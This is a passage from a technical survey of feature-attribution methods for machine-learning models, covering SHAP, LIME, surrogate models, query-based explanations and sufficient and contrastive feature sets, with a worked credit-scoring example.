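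The evidence for trained models is experimental. Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on tabular and image datasets, then used attributions to test hypotheses about how the networks behave near particular inputs. They plotted the results as ROC curves, which show the trade-off between sensitivity and false alarms as the threshold for rejecting the null hypothesis changes. The curves for SHAP and integrated gradients mostly stayed near the diagonal line that guessing would produce. Methods that concentrate on inputs close to the one being explained had mixed results.

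Nobody designed these networks to defeat an attribution method, so the failure isn't limited to functions like model B. But an ROC curve covers only rules that compare an attribution with a threshold, while the theorem covers every possible rule. A reader using a different rule might therefore learn more from the same attributions.

Results from other experiments are less consistent about which part of an attribution to trust. *AttributionLab* (2023) uses controlled settings in which the researchers know the relevant features. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation to Shapley values for neural networks, located those features well but often got the direction of their effect wrong. These errors may be partly due to the approximation.

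*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares SHAP scores for features extracted from a language model's internal activity with measured causal effects. Most of the associations disappeared after correction for multiple comparisons. More encouragingly, local attributions still predicted the direction of the effects better than global ones did. However, the study tested deletions, which are not small changes around an input.

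### Smaller neighbourhoods and closer baselines

Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that gradients pass the test if the neighbourhood is small enough. The Taylor bound gives a safe size of 2g/β, where g is the slope and the curvature is at most β. Shrinking the neighbourhood doesn't help SHAP or integrated gradients if the baseline stays fixed. The outputs of models A and B still move in opposite directions around 0.75, however small the neighbourhood is.

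*On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (2021) instead moves the baseline, comparing x with individuals from its immediate neighbourhood, so the theorem's first assumption may no longer hold. But a nearby baseline isn't enough to show whether a model's output rises or falls around x. If the baseline is uniform between 0.65 and 0.85, models A and B both average 0.75, so both attributions are zero. A baseline from 0.65 to 0.75 gives attributions of 0.05 for A and −0.05 for B, because all the comparisons are on one side of the applicant.

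*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) takes its baseline from inputs that receive a different decision. It also gives each feature an arrow, which points up if the applicant's value is below the baseline values and down if it is above them. With a cut-off of 0.8, the arrow points up under model A, where the approved applicants are all above 0.8, and down under model B, where they lie between 0.45 and 0.7. The arrow is right in both cases, but it comes from comparing the applicant with the approved applicants and would be the same without the Shapley values.

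Comparing one case with another specific case may help too. In *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025), pairwise Shapley values for house prices had the expected sign more often than those from the other methods tested. For instance, larger floor areas raised the estimated price and traffic noise lowered it. This experiment measures agreement with people's expectations, so a faithful explanation would have scored badly if the model had learned that noise raises prices.

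### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that anyone who can query the model should first state the question and then evaluate the model at inputs relevant to it. Suppose an applicant can change one feature within a range of width δ and wants to know whether any value in that range would lead to approval. The applicant can test n random values from the range, and if the model approves one of them, the answer is certainly yes.

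The risk is that all n queries miss. To limit it, assume that the score changes by at most L per unit of the feature and that somewhere in the range it exceeds the cut-off by ε. Then:

1. The score stays above the cut-off for a distance of at least ε/L on each side of that point.
2. A random query therefore lands on an approved value with probability at least 2ε/(Lδ).
3. The chance that at least one of n queries succeeds, which is the sensitivity, is at least

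1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))^n.

The first step can go wrong when the highest score is at the edge of the range. For example, over the range from 0.65 to 0.85, Model A's score peaks at 0.85, which is 0.05 above the cut-off, so the formula gives a success rate of 1/2 per query. But only the values between 0.8 and 0.85, a quarter of the range, lead to approval. Replacing 2ε with ε in the formula fixes the problem.

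With a success rate of 1/4, eleven random queries find an approval with about 96% probability. The same is true of model B, where the approved values are between 0.65 and 0.7. The successful query also shows the applicant which way to move. Anyone who guessed that the score was fairly simple would try the two ends of the range first and need only two queries.

The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features changed at once. Suppose that approval requires each feature to fall within a particular 40% of its range. With ten features, a random query succeeds with probability 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 10,000, so a 90% chance of at least one success takes about 22,000 queries. With 20 features, it takes about 210 million.

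The 22,000 queries are few for an attribution method, fewer than the 74,000 random orders that guarantee an estimate of an interventional Shapley value to within 0.01. With hundreds of features, though, blind sampling is infeasible, and a search would have to use gradients or some knowledge of the model's structure.

Cheon and colleagues apply direct queries to credit decisions. Their *responsiveness score* for a feature is the share of feasible changes to that feature that lead to approval:

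μj(x) = Pr[ f(x + a) = approval | a is a feasible change to feature j ].

In their illustration, a 24-year-old applicant has three loans and no guarantor. Reducing the loans to two or none would lead to approval, but reducing them to one would not, so loans score 2/3 because two of the three changes work. Adding a guarantor would lead to approval, so that feature scores 1. Age scores 0 because the applicant can't change it. Unlike an attribution of zero, a score of 0 means exactly that no feasible change to that feature alone would lead to approval.

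This takes more information than SHAP does, because someone has to specify which changes are feasible and how they affect other entries on the form. For example, an applicant can't lengthen their account history without getting older. If every feature scores 0, the applicant may still get the loan by changing several features together. The score also doesn't measure how much a feature has to change, so the person in the example who heard only that loans matter might pay off two and be refused again.

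### How much depends on the worst case

The proof pairs a model with a partner built to have the same attribution. The explained model can be ordinary, like model A, and the partner only has to be a model that the reader can't rule out. A score that is highest for a moderate number of credit accounts is quite plausible, so the objection that a real lender would never train the partner is weaker than it seems. Günther and colleagues likewise show that SHAP is uninformative for every tree in the class of decision trees of any depth, not just for specially constructed ones.

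A better version of the objection is that the reader often knows more about the model than the theorem allows. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, attribute the negative result to assumptions that are too general, and show what happens when the model is smooth. They consider methods that are complete for a single baseline x′, additive, and give zero to features the model ignores. For a twice-differentiable f, each feature's attribution is then

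φj = (∂f/∂xj)·(xj − xj′) + a remainder.

If the features lie between 0 and 1, the vector of remainders has length at most L·d·M/2, where M is the largest curvature of f, d is the number of features, and L limits how much the attribution can change when the model's outputs change slightly. So for a nearly linear model, all such methods give roughly the slope times the distance from the baseline, and the reader can recover the slope.

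In the credit accounts example, the applicant's attribution is 0.75 with a blank form as the baseline. If the slope at 0.75 were zero or negative, the score could rise by at most (M/2)·0.75² between the blank form and the applicant, by the Taylor bound. That is less than 0.75 whenever M is below 8/3. So if the curvature is known to be below 8/3, the slope must be positive, and slightly more accounts would raise the score. This condition rules out Model B, whose kinks have no finite curvature.

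Taimeskhanov and Garreau extend their result to ReLU networks by smoothing out the kinks. The resulting bound isn't useful, because M grows without limit as the smoothed network gets closer to the original. For smooth networks, the bound also grows with the number of features. Anyone who has shown that M is small can instead use the gradient, which gives the slope directly.

Other background knowledge can also show an applicant the direction of an effect without an attribution. For example, a lender might guarantee that its score never falls as income rises.

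### Were attributions meant to show nearby behaviour?

Defenders of SHAP can also reply that it was designed to compare a case with a baseline and does so correctly. The applicant's score is 0.25 above average under all three models. In *Shapley Values*, Molnar illustrates the role of the comparison with a classifier that gives a penguin a low probability of being female. When the reference data contain only penguins of the same species, body weight is the main reason for the low probability. Molnar advises choosing a meaningful reference dataset, since the values can't be interpreted without it.

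This defence is correct but limited, and it is consistent with the theorem. Accepting it means giving up many uses of attributions, including the credit letters. The defender must also still explain what each feature's share of the comparison means when there are several features.

Bordt and colleagues describe one way to supply such a meaning. You list the properties that any formal version of an idea must have, then prove that only one candidate has them all. The axioms for Shapley values look like an argument of this kind. But if importance includes how the output responds to small changes in x, completeness is a poor property to start from, because it ties the attributions to the output at the baseline, which can be far from x.

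Günther and colleagues consider uninformative explanations a smaller problem in exploratory analysis and debugging than in legal or safety-critical settings. A developer can use a surprising attribution to decide which feature to query first, and wastes only a few queries if it is misleading. An applicant refused credit usually can't query the model, and may spend a year opening credit accounts before finding out that the attribution was misleading.

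## Surrogate models: fitting a simple function around one input

A surrogate model is a function simple enough to read, usually a weighted sum of features, fitted to the original model's scores at many inputs near an applicant. Its coefficients serve as the explanation. The best-known method of this kind is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), introduced in 2016.

### How LIME works

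LIME explains the output at an input x in four steps:

1. Create many altered versions of x.
2. Give each version a weight that shrinks as the version gets less similar to x.
3. Query the model on every version.
4. Fit a linear model to the outputs by weighted least squares, often keeping only a few features.

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analyses the default software for tables of continuous features, which splits each feature's range into four bins that hold equal shares of the data. To create an altered form, the software picks a bin at random for each feature and then draws a value from a bell curve cut off at the edges of that bin. The linear model's inputs are yes/no features computed from these values, such as whether the altered income is in the same bin as the applicant's. An explanation therefore reads something like "income between £28,000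 and £41,000: +0.12".

If m of the d features land in a different bin from the applicant's, the altered form gets the weight

exp(−m / (2ν²)),

where ν is a setting called the bandwidth. The default is ν = √(0.75d), with 5,000 altered forms. With that bandwidth, a form that differs from the applicant's in every bin still gets a weight of exp(−2/3), or 0.51, while one that matches in every bin gets 1. The altered forms also come from the whole range of the data. So the default explanation is much less local than its name suggests.

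### The neighbourhood changes the answer

It is easier to see the effect of the neighbourhood without bins. Take the credit score x1·x2² and fit a linear function directly to the scores of inputs spread uniformly over a square of half-width δ around (1, 1). With x1 = 1 + u and x2 = 1 + v, the score is

(1 + u)(1 + v)² = 1 + u + 2v + v² + 2uv + uv².

Here u and v are independent, and each is symmetric around zero. The least-squares slope for income is E[u·f]/E[u²]. Only the terms u and uv² contribute, so the slope is 1 + E[v²] = 1 + δ²/3. For the repayment record, only the term 2v contributes, so the slope is 2.

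A tiny square gives the gradient, (1, 2). A half-width of 0.5 gives an income slope of 1.08, and a half-width of 1 gives 1.33. All three results are correct. The slope rises because income counts for more among people with good repayment records, and a wider square includes people with much better records than the applicant's.

If f has no jumps, each fitted slope is a weighted average of the model's own slopes over the square. For income, the weight is proportional to δ² − u², so slopes near the middle of the square count most. This average can have a different sign from the slope at the applicant's position. For example, Model B from the previous section, whose score peaks at a moderate number of credit accounts, has a slope of −1 around the applicant's position of 0.75. A line fitted between 0.65 and 0.85 also has a slope of −1, but a line fitted to the whole scale from 0 to 1 has a slope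 of +0.875.

Surrogates can also describe a model whose output jumps, where gradients are useless. Suppose a model outputs 1 (approval) for incomes at least 0.1 above the applicant's and 0 (refusal) for lower incomes. A line fitted to the decisions within 0.2 of the applicant's income has a slope of about 2.8, while a line fitted within 0.05 is flat because every decision in that range is a refusal.

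### What LIME's coefficients measure

Garreau and von Luxburg prove that LIME's coefficients settle down as the number of altered forms grows, and they give a formula for the limit. Their analysis leaves out feature selection and the small penalty that the software puts on large coefficients, which makes almost no difference at the default settings. The formula for feature j can be rewritten as

βj = E[ f | feature j is in the applicant's bin ] − E[ f | feature j is in another bin ],

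where both averages run over the altered forms and use LIME's weights.

The coefficients therefore have several useful properties. A feature that the model ignores gets a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise, even if it is closely related to features that the model uses. The coefficients for a sum of two models are the sums of their coefficients. Two models with nearly the same outputs get nearly the same coefficients. With two features and the default settings, if the outputs never differ by more than 0.001, the coefficients differ by at most about 0.006. Tiny fluctuations in the output that would greatly change a gradient therefore have little effect on the coefficients.

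These properties make LIME linear in the sense Bilodeau and colleagues use, but LIME isn't complete, so their theorem on complete and linear attributions doesn't apply to it.

The best-known result is that, when the model is linear, LIME's coefficient for each feature is proportional to the model's partial derivative with respect to that feature. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) first proved this for a modified version of LIME in *Explaining the Explainer*, and they later extended it to the default version. However, the constant of proportionality can be zero or negative. In the default version, it is the feature's mean in the applicant's bin minus the average of its means in the other bins.

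For example, suppose the score equals income, and incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 1. With four bins, the means are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875.

| Applicant's income | Coefficient with four bins | Coefficient with five bins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.48 | −1/6 | 0 |
| 0.52 | +1/6 | 0 |

The coefficient of −1/6 correctly reflects that people in the second-lowest quarter of incomes score below the average for the other quarters, but an applicant could easily conclude that a higher income would lower their score. With five bins, both incomes are in the middle bin, whose mean equals the average of the others, so income gets a coefficient of zero even though it is the only feature the model uses. Garreau and von Luxburg produced the same effect with a linear model of ten features, where switching from four bins to five brought all the coefficients close to zero.

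In the modified version, the weights depend on the distance between the altered input and the original, and the choice of bandwidth alone can reduce a feature's coefficient to zero. For the model 10·x1 − 10·x2 with eight unused features, a bandwidth of 1 gave coefficients of about 11.4 for x1 and −4.1 for x2, although the two slopes are equally steep. At a bandwidth of 0.53, the coefficient of x2 dropped to zero while that of x1 did not.

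In the default version of LIME, the bandwidth doesn't affect the coefficients fitted to a linear model, because all the bins of a feature that don't contain the input get the same weight. For other models the bandwidth does affect the coefficients, and it can change their signs, as Garreau and von Luxburg found with a model trained on wine data. They recommend a large bandwidth, since very small ones push every coefficient towards zero. A large bandwidth makes the coefficients steadier but the explanation even less local.

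LIME also cannot distinguish between people who fall in the same bins. Suppose the lender's population is spread uniformly over the unit square. For the credit score x1·x2², default LIME gives the applicant at (1, 1) coefficients of about 0.19 for income and 0.31 for the repayment record. It gives the same coefficients to everyone in the top quarter for both features, including someone at (0.76, 0.76), whose score of 0.44 leads to a refusal. The surrogate predicts a score of about 0.54 for both people.

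Decision trees cause a different problem, because LIME can give a large coefficient to a feature that has no effect near the input. For example, a tree might approve one small rectangle of incomes and debts and refuse everyone else. An applicant far from the rectangle would still be refused after any small change. But if their income is in the same bin as the rectangle's, LIME can give income a large positive coefficient, since it counts how many features fall in different bins and ignores how far apart the bins are. Garreau and von Luxburg note that such alignments become rarer as the number of features grows.

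### LIME for text

For text, LIME deletes random words from the document and fits a linear model whose features record which words remain. There are no bins, so the results are easier to interpret. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, study models that use TF-IDF, a number for each word that is high when the word is frequent in the document and rare elsewhere. If the model is linear in these numbers and the bandwidth is large, a word's coefficient is approximately

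1.36 × (the model's coefficient for the word) × (the word's TF-IDF).

The approximation also matched their experiments at the default bandwidth. They then tried a small decision tree that returns 1 if a review contains "food" or contains both "about" and "everything". LIME gave these three words large coefficients and the other words coefficients near zero, as one would hope.

The bandwidth can still change the sign of a coefficient. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's examples, the word "came" had a negative coefficient at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. The default is 0.25, and they know of no principled way to choose a bandwidth.

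### Eight methods as local approximations

Other methods depend on a neighbourhood too, although their users may not notice that they have chosen one. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight common methods all fit a linear function g to f by minimising an average loss over random inputs:

g* = the linear function g with the smallest E[ loss(f, g) ] over the neighbourhood.

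The methods differ in where the inputs come from and in whether g has to match the model's outputs or its slopes.

| Method | Inputs | What g matches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C-LIME (LIME with continuous noise) | x plus Gaussian noise | Outputs |
| SmoothGrad | x plus Gaussian noise | Slopes |
| Gradient | x plus Gaussian noise that shrinks to nothing | Slopes |
| Integrated gradients | Points on the line from a zero baseline to x | Slopes |
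| Gradient × input | The last stretch of that line, next to x | Slopes |
| LIME | x with random features switched off | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | The same, with weights that produce Shapley values | Outputs |
| Occlusion | x with one feature switched at a time | Outputs |

Matching slopes leads to the gradient methods. A linear function has the same slopes everywhere, so the best fit is the single vector with the smallest average squared distance from the gradients, which is their mean. SmoothGrad computes this mean over Gaussian noise. Some methods, including guided backpropagation and DeepLIFT, don't fit the framework.

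Han and colleagues propose a minimum standard that if f is linear, the method should return f. With continuous features and f(x) = w1·x1 + … + wd·xd, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return the weights wj. The other five methods return the products wj·xj. Experiments on a linear model of life expectancy, trained on 2,938 World Health Organization records, matched these results for the methods tested. Han and colleagues therefore recommend the first three methods for continuous features, and LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion for yes/no features.

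The standard seems too strict, because wj·xj correctly measures a different quantity, which is how much feature j moved the score from a baseline of zero. Han and colleagues acknowledge that a small change to the loss would make these methods return wj. Their stronger objection is to methods that switch features on and off, which test each feature only at its actual value and at zero. If the output varies between those two values but is the same at both, the method will treat the feature as irrelevant.

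### No free lunch

Han and colleagues also prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let D be the smallest worst-case error that any linear function can achieve over all inputs. Then for every linear explanation g, however well it fits near x, there is another neighbourhood in which its largest error is at least D. This is because, by the definition of D, g has an error of at least D at some input, and any neighbourhood containing that input includes this error.

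For the credit score, D is at least 1/4 even if only the corners of the unit square count. Every linear function satisfies

g(0, 0) + g(1, 1) = g(1, 0) + g(0, 1),

but the actual scores add up to 1 on the left and 0 on the right. The four errors must make up this difference of 1, so at least one of them is 1/4 or more.

The theorem shows that no single linear explanation of a nonlinear model is accurate everywhere, which is a weaker result than its name suggests. It gives no limit on how far away the bad neighbourhood is, and it is trivial when f is linear, since D is then zero. It also applies only to a fixed explanation, so a method that takes the neighbourhood as a setting could still give the best linear fit for each neighbourhood.

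The experiments are more useful to practitioners. Han and colleagues explained 100 predictions of a neural network trained on the life-expectancy data, then altered the features that each method ranked lowest. If a method is good, altering these features should hardly affect the prediction. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient × input did best when the researchers set the features to zero, while SmoothGrad and the gradient did best when they added Gaussian noise. They found the same pattern with other networks and with data on home-equity loans. So a benchmark that deletes features favours methods that delete features, and it can't show which method is better for an applicant considering a small change.

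### How many queries are enough?

The convergence theorem for default LIME covers any model whose outputs stay between −C and C. With d features, p bins and bandwidth ν, the coefficients are within ε of their limits with probability at least 1 − η if the number of samples n is large enough. The more demanding of its two conditions is usually

n ≥ 2¹⁵·C²·d⁷·p⁸·exp(2/ν²)·log(8d/η) / (c^(4d)·ε²),

where c = 1/p + (1 − 1/p)·exp(−1/(2ν²)). For the two-feature credit score with default settings, an error of 0.1 and 95% probability, this comes to about 4 quadrillion samples.

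The theorem for text requires even more samples. The number grows like d⁹·exp(10/ν²), where d is the number of distinct words in the document and ν is the bandwidth. For 30 distinct words and the default bandwidth, this product alone exceeds 10⁸⁰.

The proofs use very loose inequalities, so these numbers are not practical advice. In the experiments, LIME's coefficients clustered around the predicted values with 5,000 samples or fewer. The formulas for the limits are the valuable part of this theory. Running LIME several times and comparing the results is a better way to check whether 5,000 samples are enough in a particular case.

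LIME can always draw more samples, but some methods can't. MAPLE, for instance, fits all its local surrogates to one fixed set of real cases, giving more weight to the cases near each explained input. This avoids unrealistic combinations of features, but a surrogate may overfit the few cases near it. Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020), in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, prove a bound for this setting. Up to constants, and with high probability over the m cases,

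error on new cases ≤ error on the m cases + ρ·R·ln m.

The error measures the difference between the model's output for a real case and the prediction from the surrogate of a random point near it. R is the Rademacher complexity of the simple functions, typically about 1/√m. The factor ρ increases as the neighbourhoods overlap less, from 1 if they all coincide to √m if they are completely separate.

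In a simple setting where each neighbourhood covers a share s of the data, ρ is 1/√s. Then ρ·R is about 1/√(ms), where ms is the number of cases in a neighbourhood. With 10,000 cases and neighbourhoods that each cover 1% of them, this product is about 0.1. If each neighbourhood contains only one case, the product is about 1 and the bound is useless.

Wider neighbourhoods make surrogates more reliable on new cases, until they become too wide for the simple function to approximate the model. Li and colleagues saw this trade-off in neural networks trained on several small datasets. The bound on surrogate error covers only the average over cases, so the surrogate for any one case may still be poor. The bound also requires cases outside the model's training data, and it is not very informative for images, whose neighbourhoods hardly overlap.

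### An information limit on masked queries

Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, use the theory of noisy communication to answer the more general question of whether any method could recover an explanation from a given number of queries. They assume that k of the d features have nonzero coefficients. Each query hides some of the features and returns the sum of the coefficients of the visible ones, plus random noise. The task is to identify exactly which k features have nonzero coefficients.

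Identifying them takes log2(d choose k) bits of information, which is roughly k·log2(d/k) when k is much smaller than d. If a query supplies at most B bits, then any method needs at least about

k·log2(d/k) / B

queries. Karakaya and Ercetin prove that at any fixed rate of queries below this limit, the probability of a mistake approaches 1 as the problem grows. Above the limit, an exhaustive search over all sets of k features eventually succeeds.

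The main simulation has 12 features, two of which matter, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. There are 66 possible pairs, so identifying the right one takes 6.0 bits. The coefficients have a variance of 1, so each query supplies at most (1/2)·log2(1 + 2/0.01) = 3.8 bits. The simple bound therefore shows only that one query isn't enough. Exhaustive search started to succeed at close to the minimum number of queries given by a more careful estimate. Lasso, a sparse regression of the kind used with LIME, needed more queries, and ordinary least squares, which resembles KernelSHAP, needed the most.

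The theorem depends on the noise assumption. Most trained models return the same output each time they are given the same input, and as the noise shrinks to zero, the information in one query grows without limit. For example, if feature j adds either nothing or 2^j points to a score, a single exact answer shows which features contributed. Karakaya and Ercetin treat a model's departures from linearity as another kind of noise, but they say this gives a lower bound on the information a query can carry, and an impossibility proof needs an upper bound. Their theorem therefore doesn't establish a limit for ordinary deterministic models.

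They also tested photographs. The "model" added up the brightness of an astronaut's face, with some noise, and the features were patches of the picture. With 300 queries, the explanations were accurate when there were well under 150 patches, but their accuracy collapsed as the number approached 300. With 800 queries, an explanation with about 60 patches located the face, but one with a feature for each of about 10,000 pixels failed. The regression they used has one unknown per patch, so with 300 queries it would do poorly near 300 patches anyway, and a better method might not. Still, using fewer, larger patches is sensible when queries are limited.

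### Reading a surrogate that fits well

Suppose a lender has fitted a linear function to the credit score on the square of half-width 0.5 around (1, 1), with no sampling error:

g(x1, x2) = 13/12 + (13/12)·(x1 − 1) + 2·(x2 − 1).

This surrogate accounts for 93% of the variation in scores on the square, with a mean squared error of 0.034, which supports conclusions about the square as a whole. Averaged with the weights described earlier, the model's slopes are 13/12 for income and 2 for the repayment record. By Chebyshev's inequality, the error exceeds t on at most a fraction 0.034/t² of the square, so it exceeds 0.5 on at most 14% of it.

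It doesn't support a conclusion about any one change. If the applicant's income rises to 1.5 and their repayment record falls to 0.5, the surrogate predicts 0.625, which is above the cut-off of 0.5. The actual score is 0.375, so the lender would refuse the loan. To cover every change within the square, the lender would have to report the largest error, which is 0.75 here. Sampling can't establish that figure without a limit on how fast the model's score changes between samples.

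The surrogate's good fit inside the square is no evidence that it fits the model outside the square. For a blank form, for example, the surrogate predicts −2, while the model returns 0. Fitting a new surrogate in each region may help, but Günther and colleagues conjecture that a model can have useful local explanations at every input only if the model is already simple.

Even within the neighbourhood, the averages describe the sampled inputs, which may not resemble real applicants. LIME draws each feature separately, so, like interventional Shapley values, it can rely on combinations of features that no real applicant has. A surrogate can therefore fit the samples closely but the lender's actual customers badly. Measuring its error on real cases near the applicant, as Li and colleagues do, would detect this.

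## Sets of features that are enough to fix the prediction

A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the model's decision, whatever values the other features take. A surrogate doesn't give this guarantee, because it can fit the model well on average and still be wrong about a particular change to the input.

Suppose a lender approves applicants who have a high income (A) and no debts (B), or who have a guarantor (C). The rule is "(A and B) or C". An applicant with a high income, no debts and no guarantor (A = 1, B = 1, C = 0) gets the loan.

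### Sufficient and contrastive sets

A set S of features is sufficient at x if f(z) = f(x) for every input z that agrees with x on S. It is minimal if removing any feature makes it insufficient. Researchers usually call minimal sufficient sets abductive explanations, and *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) lists "prime implicant explanations" and "sufficient reasons" as other names.

For this applicant, the only minimal sufficient set is {A, B}. A high income alone isn't enough, because the lender refuses people with a high income, debts and no guarantor. The set {A, B, C} is sufficient but not minimal.

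A set of features is contrastive if changing only those features can flip the decision. The minimal contrastive sets here are {A} and {B}, because either losing the high income or taking on debts would lead to a refusal. Gaining a guarantor would not, so {C} isn't contrastive.

A set S of features is sufficient exactly when it shares at least one feature with every minimal contrastive set, which makes it a "hitting set" of them. If a contrastive set lies entirely outside S, changing it flips the decision while S stays fixed, so S isn't sufficient. Conversely, if S isn't sufficient, some change outside S flips the decision, and the changed features contain a minimal contrastive set. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) shows that the minimal sufficient sets are the minimal hitting sets of the minimal contrastive sets, and vice versa. In the example, a set needs both A and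 B to hit {A} and {B}, while either feature alone hits {A, B}.

If the applicant also had a guarantor, the minimal sufficient sets would be {A, B} and {C}, and the minimal contrastive sets would be {A, C} and {B, C}. Both sufficient sets are minimal, but {C} is the smallest.

The numbers of minimal sufficient sets and minimal contrastive sets can differ greatly. Suppose a lender needs proof of 20 facts and accepts either of two documents for each. If an applicant sends all 40 documents, the approval has 20 minimal contrastive sets, one for each pair of documents, but 2²⁰ (about a million) minimal sufficient sets.

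For decision trees with yes/no features, *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows how to find all the minimal contrastive sets in polynomial time. For each leaf with a different decision, the method lists the features that keep the applicant from reaching it, then discards any list that contains another. For neural networks, *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) reports that collecting contrastive sets and computing their smallest hitting set is often faster than searching for the smallest sufficient set directly.

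### Irrelevant features with non-zero Shapley values

Shapley values give a different picture of the same decision. Let the baseline be uniform, so that all eight combinations of A, B and C are equally likely. The average outputs are:

| Known features | Average output |
| --- | --- |
| None | 5/8 |
| A = 1, or B = 1 | 3/4 |
| C = 0 | 1/4 |
| A = 1 and B = 1 | 1 |
| C = 0 and one of A = 1, B = 1 | 1/2 |
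| All three | 1 |

Revealing C lowers the average by 3/8 if C comes first, by 1/4 if it comes second, and by 0 if it comes last. These three positions are equally likely, so C's Shapley value is −(3/8 + 1/4)/3 = −5/24. A and B get 7/24 each, and the three values sum to 3/8, the difference between the output of 1 and the average of 5/8.

So C has a non-zero value although it is in no minimal sufficient set. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva call such a feature irrelevant to the prediction. A relevant feature belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) explains that this is equivalent to belonging to at least one minimal contrastive set. Huang and Marques-Silva argue that irrelevant features should get no importance, and therefore that Shapley values can mislead people. *A Refutation of Shapley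 Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can even outrank relevant ones in yes/no functions with any number of variables.

*Explainability is Not a Game*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, illustrates this problem using a model that predicts how many extracurricular activities each student at a college does. The model predicts 1 for every honors student. Among the others, it predicts 7 for arts students from urban households, 4 for arts students from non-urban households and 0 for everyone else. For an honors student of science from an urban household, honors status alone fixes the prediction. But with a uniform baseline, honors status has a Shapley value of 0, while urban household has 1/12 and field of study has −1/2.

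This example is less damaging to Shapley values than it looks, because they explain how the predicted number of activities differs from its average, 17/12, not which features fix the prediction at 1. Learning honors status first lowers the average prediction to 1, but learning it last raises the prediction from 1/2 to 1, and the effects cancel when averaged over all orders. If the output to explain is instead whether the prediction is exactly 1, honors status gets a Shapley value of 1/2 and the other features get 0.

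That remedy doesn't help with the loan rule, whose output is already yes or no. It also wouldn't help with the published decision trees that Huang and Marques-Silva tested. In a tree for diagnosing a disease from symptoms, an irrelevant feature had a larger absolute Shapley value than some relevant feature for 151 of the 768 possible patients (about 20%). In a tree for judging ripeness of fruit, this happened for 82 of 486 possible inputs (17%). These percentages give every combination of features equal weight, so they may differ from the percentages among real patients or fruit.

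One of those patients has no petechiae (small red spots on the skin), but the tree still predicts the disease. Age and the absence of vomiting are enough to fix that prediction. The absence of petechiae has a Shapley value of −0.143, compared with 0.045 for the absence of vomiting. As with the guarantor, the Shapley value correctly reflects that having no petechiae makes the disease less likely on average, although their absence makes no difference to this patient's prediction.

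The main reply to the criticism is therefore that Shapley values and relevance measure different things. Huang and Marques-Silva anticipate this reply and point out that flipping a prediction by changing as few features as possible never requires changing an irrelevant one. But this adds little to the argument, because the features in such a change form a minimal contrastive set, and irrelevant features are by definition in none of those sets.

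The reply seems right about the mathematics, but it doesn't justify the usual reading of Shapley values. An applicant who ranks features by the size of their values and concludes that the top ones secured the loan can be wrong. The sufficient set {A, B}, however, doesn't show that this applicant got the loan despite lacking something that helps other people.

Relevance is also very coarse, since a feature is either relevant or not. In *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation*, Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2023) turn it into a score, the share of minimal sufficient sets that contain the feature. For the original applicant, A and B score 1 and C scores 0. For the applicant who also has a guarantor, all three score 1/2, although C fixes the decision alone and A and B fix it only together. Yu and colleagues therefore offer a weighted version that divides each set's contribution by its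 size, which gives C 1/2 and A and B 1/4 each.

### Rules that usually hold

An explanation that guarantees the prediction without exception can require a long list of features. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) imagine a loan approval guaranteed by six conditions, including conditions on the applicant's income, debt ratio and time in employment. Among random applicants who meet the income and debt ratio conditions, whether or not they meet the others, only 2% get a different decision. Many people would prefer the shorter explanation, provided they are also told about the 2% of exceptions.

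Anchors are rules of this kind. Besides its precision, the share of matching inputs that get the same decision as x, each anchor has a coverage, the share of all inputs that satisfy the rule. With uniform inputs, some possible anchors for the original applicant are:

| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A = 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| A = 1 and C = 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| A = 1 and B = 1 | 1 | 1/4 |

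The anchors algorithm builds rules one condition at a time and estimates their precision from sampled inputs. It looks for a rule whose precision is very likely above a chosen threshold, such as 95%, and prefers qualifying rules with high coverage. The guarantee therefore involves two probabilities, one for exceptions to the rule and one for an unrepresentative sample. Both depend on the population sampled. Günther and colleagues showed that an anchor with exceptions can also be uninformative about other predictions if the model could be any decision tree.

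Probabilistic sufficient sets, like those in Blanc and colleagues' theorem, only have to reach a threshold for precision, and coverage plays no part.

Under the relaxed guarantee, a set of features can meet the threshold while a larger set that contains it does not. For example, adding C = 0 to the rule A = 1 lowers its precision from 3/4 to 1/2. Adding a feature to a strictly sufficient set, by contrast, leaves it sufficient.

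### How hard it is to find these sets

A simple procedure finds a minimal strict set. It starts with all the features and tries to remove them one at a time. Before each removal, it uses a solver to check whether any input that agrees with x on the remaining features gets a different decision. If none does, it removes the feature permanently. With d features this takes d checks, and each check is fast for a decision tree.

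The result is minimal but may not be the smallest possible set. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, and Koriche and colleagues summarize what theorists have proved about finding the smallest sets for one input:

| Task | Decision tree | Random forest | Neural network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest sufficient set | NP-hard | Σ₂ᵖ-hard | Σ₂ᵖ-hard |
| Smallest contrastive set | Polynomial time | NP-hard | NP-hard |
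| Smallest probabilistic sufficient set | NP-hard | NP^PP-hard | NP^PP-hard |

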